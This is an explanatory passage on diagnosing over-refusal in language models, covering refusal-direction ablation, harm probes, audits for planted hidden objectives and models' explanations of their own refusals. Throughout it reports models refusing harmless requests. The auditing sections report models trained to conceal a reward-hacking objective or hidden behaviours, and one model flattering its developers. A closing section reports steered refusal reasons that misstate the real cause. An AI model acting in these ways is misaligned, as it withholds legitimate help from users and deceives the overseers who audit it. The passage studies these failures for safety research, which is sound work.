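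Ablation is a crude way to repair over-refusal because it can also remove correct refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Ablating the direction for refusals of harmful requests lowered over-refusal from 55 to 25 per cent, but it also lowered correct refusals from 65 to 20 per cent. Adjusting the model separately for each task eliminated over-refusal but still lowered correct refusals to 30 per cent, less than half the original rate.

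Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal has a different direction for each task. Their main data set contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so this conclusion needs a wider test. They also found that, at the final token, over-refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them nearer to refused requests after the markers. The results may be compatible, because differences between tasks dominated the hidden states in the first study, while the clustering score in the second compared each request with only two averages.

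### From a representation to a cause

If a model represents a request as harmless at the end of the instruction but still refuses it, the refusal probably didn't happen because the model failed to recognise that the request was harmless. A low refusal threshold, a misaligned proxy or a habit learned from stock refusals could still be the cause, because each can change how the model uses its representation of harm without changing the representation itself.

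If the model represents a harmless request as harmful, that suggests a recognition error instead. As with sensitivity to trigger words, a faulty reward or correct training examples could have caused the error, or it could have existed before fine-tuning. The hidden states describe the trained policy, so neither result can identify the reward that produced that policy.

The distinction still matters for repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies requests in encoded text, notes that a damaged representation of harm requires more or better safety data, while a failure to use an intact representation requires fixing that later step. Refusal rates don't show which problem a model has. The paper's authors tried to find out with a classifier transferred from other data, but the method was so unreliable that they withdrew the result.

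Comparing a model with its version before fine-tuning can narrow down when the fault arose. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 18 pairs of models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. It used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the output of each attention or MLP component whether a request was harmful. The probes already worked on the models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not systematically make them more accurate.

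The researchers then measured how much each component increased the model's support for refusal words over compliance words. The gap between the MLPs' effects on harmful and harmless requests grew in all 18 pairs. After training, the last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64 per cent of the MLPs' positive effect, up from 23 per cent. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have taught these models to refuse based on a representation of harm they already had. If an assistant represents the Linux question as harmful but its original model did not, fine-tuning probably introduced the recognition error.

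Weng and colleagues also found that over-refused harmless requests had higher harmfulness scores than harmless requests that the models answered. This finding and Zhao and colleagues' can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose that answered harmless requests have an average clustering score of −0.3, over-refused ones −0.1 and harmful ones +0.3. The over-refused requests are still on the harmless side of zero, but closer to it. A model that refused anything above −0.2 would refuse them because its threshold was too low. Zhao and colleagues chose zero as the dividing line for convenience and acknowledge that the model's own boundary may lie elsewhere. A developer should therefore report the scores as well as the labels "harmful" and "harmless".

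### Does a probe measure harm?

These conclusions depend on whether the probe or direction measures harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give strong reasons to doubt this in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the data sets used to train them, but often failed on other data sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.5 per cent to 29.0 per cent on HarmBench.

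The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe correctly labelled only 20.6 per cent of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96.0 per cent. The probes had learned the typical form of a harmful request. They had also learned trigger words, and labelled 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests as harmful.

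Zhao and colleagues' method did much better on the XSTest requests that the models refused. One possible reason is that the harmless examples used to compute its averages included XSTest requests that the models had answered. The refused requests may have resembled that harmless average partly because the same people wrote the refused and answered requests in a similar style. Wang and colleagues took their harmless examples from ordinary instruction and question sets, where requests seldom sound dangerous. A fairer test would compute the harmful average from XSTest's unsafe questions, so that "kill a Python process" counted toward the harmless average and "kill a person" toward the harmful one.

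A valid probe can still detect information that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) examined a model that reads images and text, using inputs that were harmful only in combination. Every direction tested separated the harmful combinations from benign inputs with an AUC of at least 0.80, but the paper concludes that recognising harm did not control refusal. A developer should therefore check whether steering along a direction, or ablating it, changes refusals before using that direction to explain the model's behaviour.

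A high AUC can also mask large differences in performance where false alarms have to be rare, as *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) warns. For example, if scores for harmful and harmless requests follow equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.95 means that the two averages are about 2.33 standard deviations apart (d′). A cut-off that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless requests would then miss half of the harmful ones.

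Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Zhao and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and describe their work as an existence proof, not a full account of how models represent harm. Larger models may organise harm and refusal differently. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on models of up to 72 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't solve the validity problem. Usually only the developer can run these tests on a proprietary assistant, because outsiders can't access its hidden states.

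### Searching for a hidden objective

All the tests so far start with a suspected fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a fault without knowing what it was. They trained a model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, meaning that it sought a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams discovered the objective. This is encouraging for diagnosing misaligned proxies, but it concerns a single model with a fault the researchers had planted.

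Two of the techniques from that project work without access to hidden states, but they need control over the exact text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In the other, the model continues raw text without any chat formatting.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared these techniques with others on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. When a second model supplied it with many varied prompts, the success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with raw text continuation, 53.2 per cent with simulated user messages and 51.6 per cent with replies whose opening words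 the investigator had chosen.

Tools that used hidden states did less well overall than those that didn't, though they helped in some cases. For example, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks hidden states down into interpretable features. Other tools that didn't use hidden states did even better. Access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, at least with this investigator.

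The behaviour closest to over-refusal was withholding information from users who might harm animals. The agent found it in 60 of 64 runs using only chat, because the models showed it openly. But the agent only had to name the behaviour, which a developer investigating over-refusal already knows. The researchers also created the behaviours with example conversations or descriptive documents instead of a faulty reward, so the benchmark can't show how well these tools trace a behaviour to a reward.

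A developer who no longer has the training data may still learn about it by having the model simulate user messages. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When it had to write user messages, its simulated users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed what its training conversations had been like. An over-refusing assistant might similarly write the kinds of requests that were in its safety examples.

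### Asking the model

Asking a model about its refusals is easier than examining its internal representations, but its answers are harder to trust. In Gondil's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether it would refuse with 95.7 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 with 93.0 per cent, GPT-5.2 with 88.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B with 80.0 per cent. On requests that the models refused between 20 and 40 per cent of the time, accuracy was only 55.6 to 77.8 per cent. Confidence ratings did not always help identify errors, since GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80 per cent of its wrong predictions. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent when Gondil counted only full refusals.

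A model could predict its own refusals accurately by estimating whether a cautious assistant would refuse, without using any information about its own workings. The experiment didn't test whether another model could predict the same refusals equally well. A correct prediction also doesn't explain the refusal. But requests that a model rates as harmless and still predicts it will refuse would be good candidates for the tests on hidden states.

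A model's stated reasons for refusing can also be misleading. When Joad and colleagues steered models towards refusal, the choice of direction had little effect on how often the models refused, but it changed the explanations they gave. Some directions produced refusals stressing that the model was not human, while others produced moral objections or warnings about illegality. The steering caused the extra refusals, so the stated reasons were not the real cause.

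Trying to make a model more honest doesn't reliably help. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models along an internal direction meant to increase honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have. The investigating agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate with chat alone. If an assistant says it refused the Linux question because the request was illegal, the developer should treat this explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for example by replacing "kill" with "stop" and checking whether the assistant still refuses.
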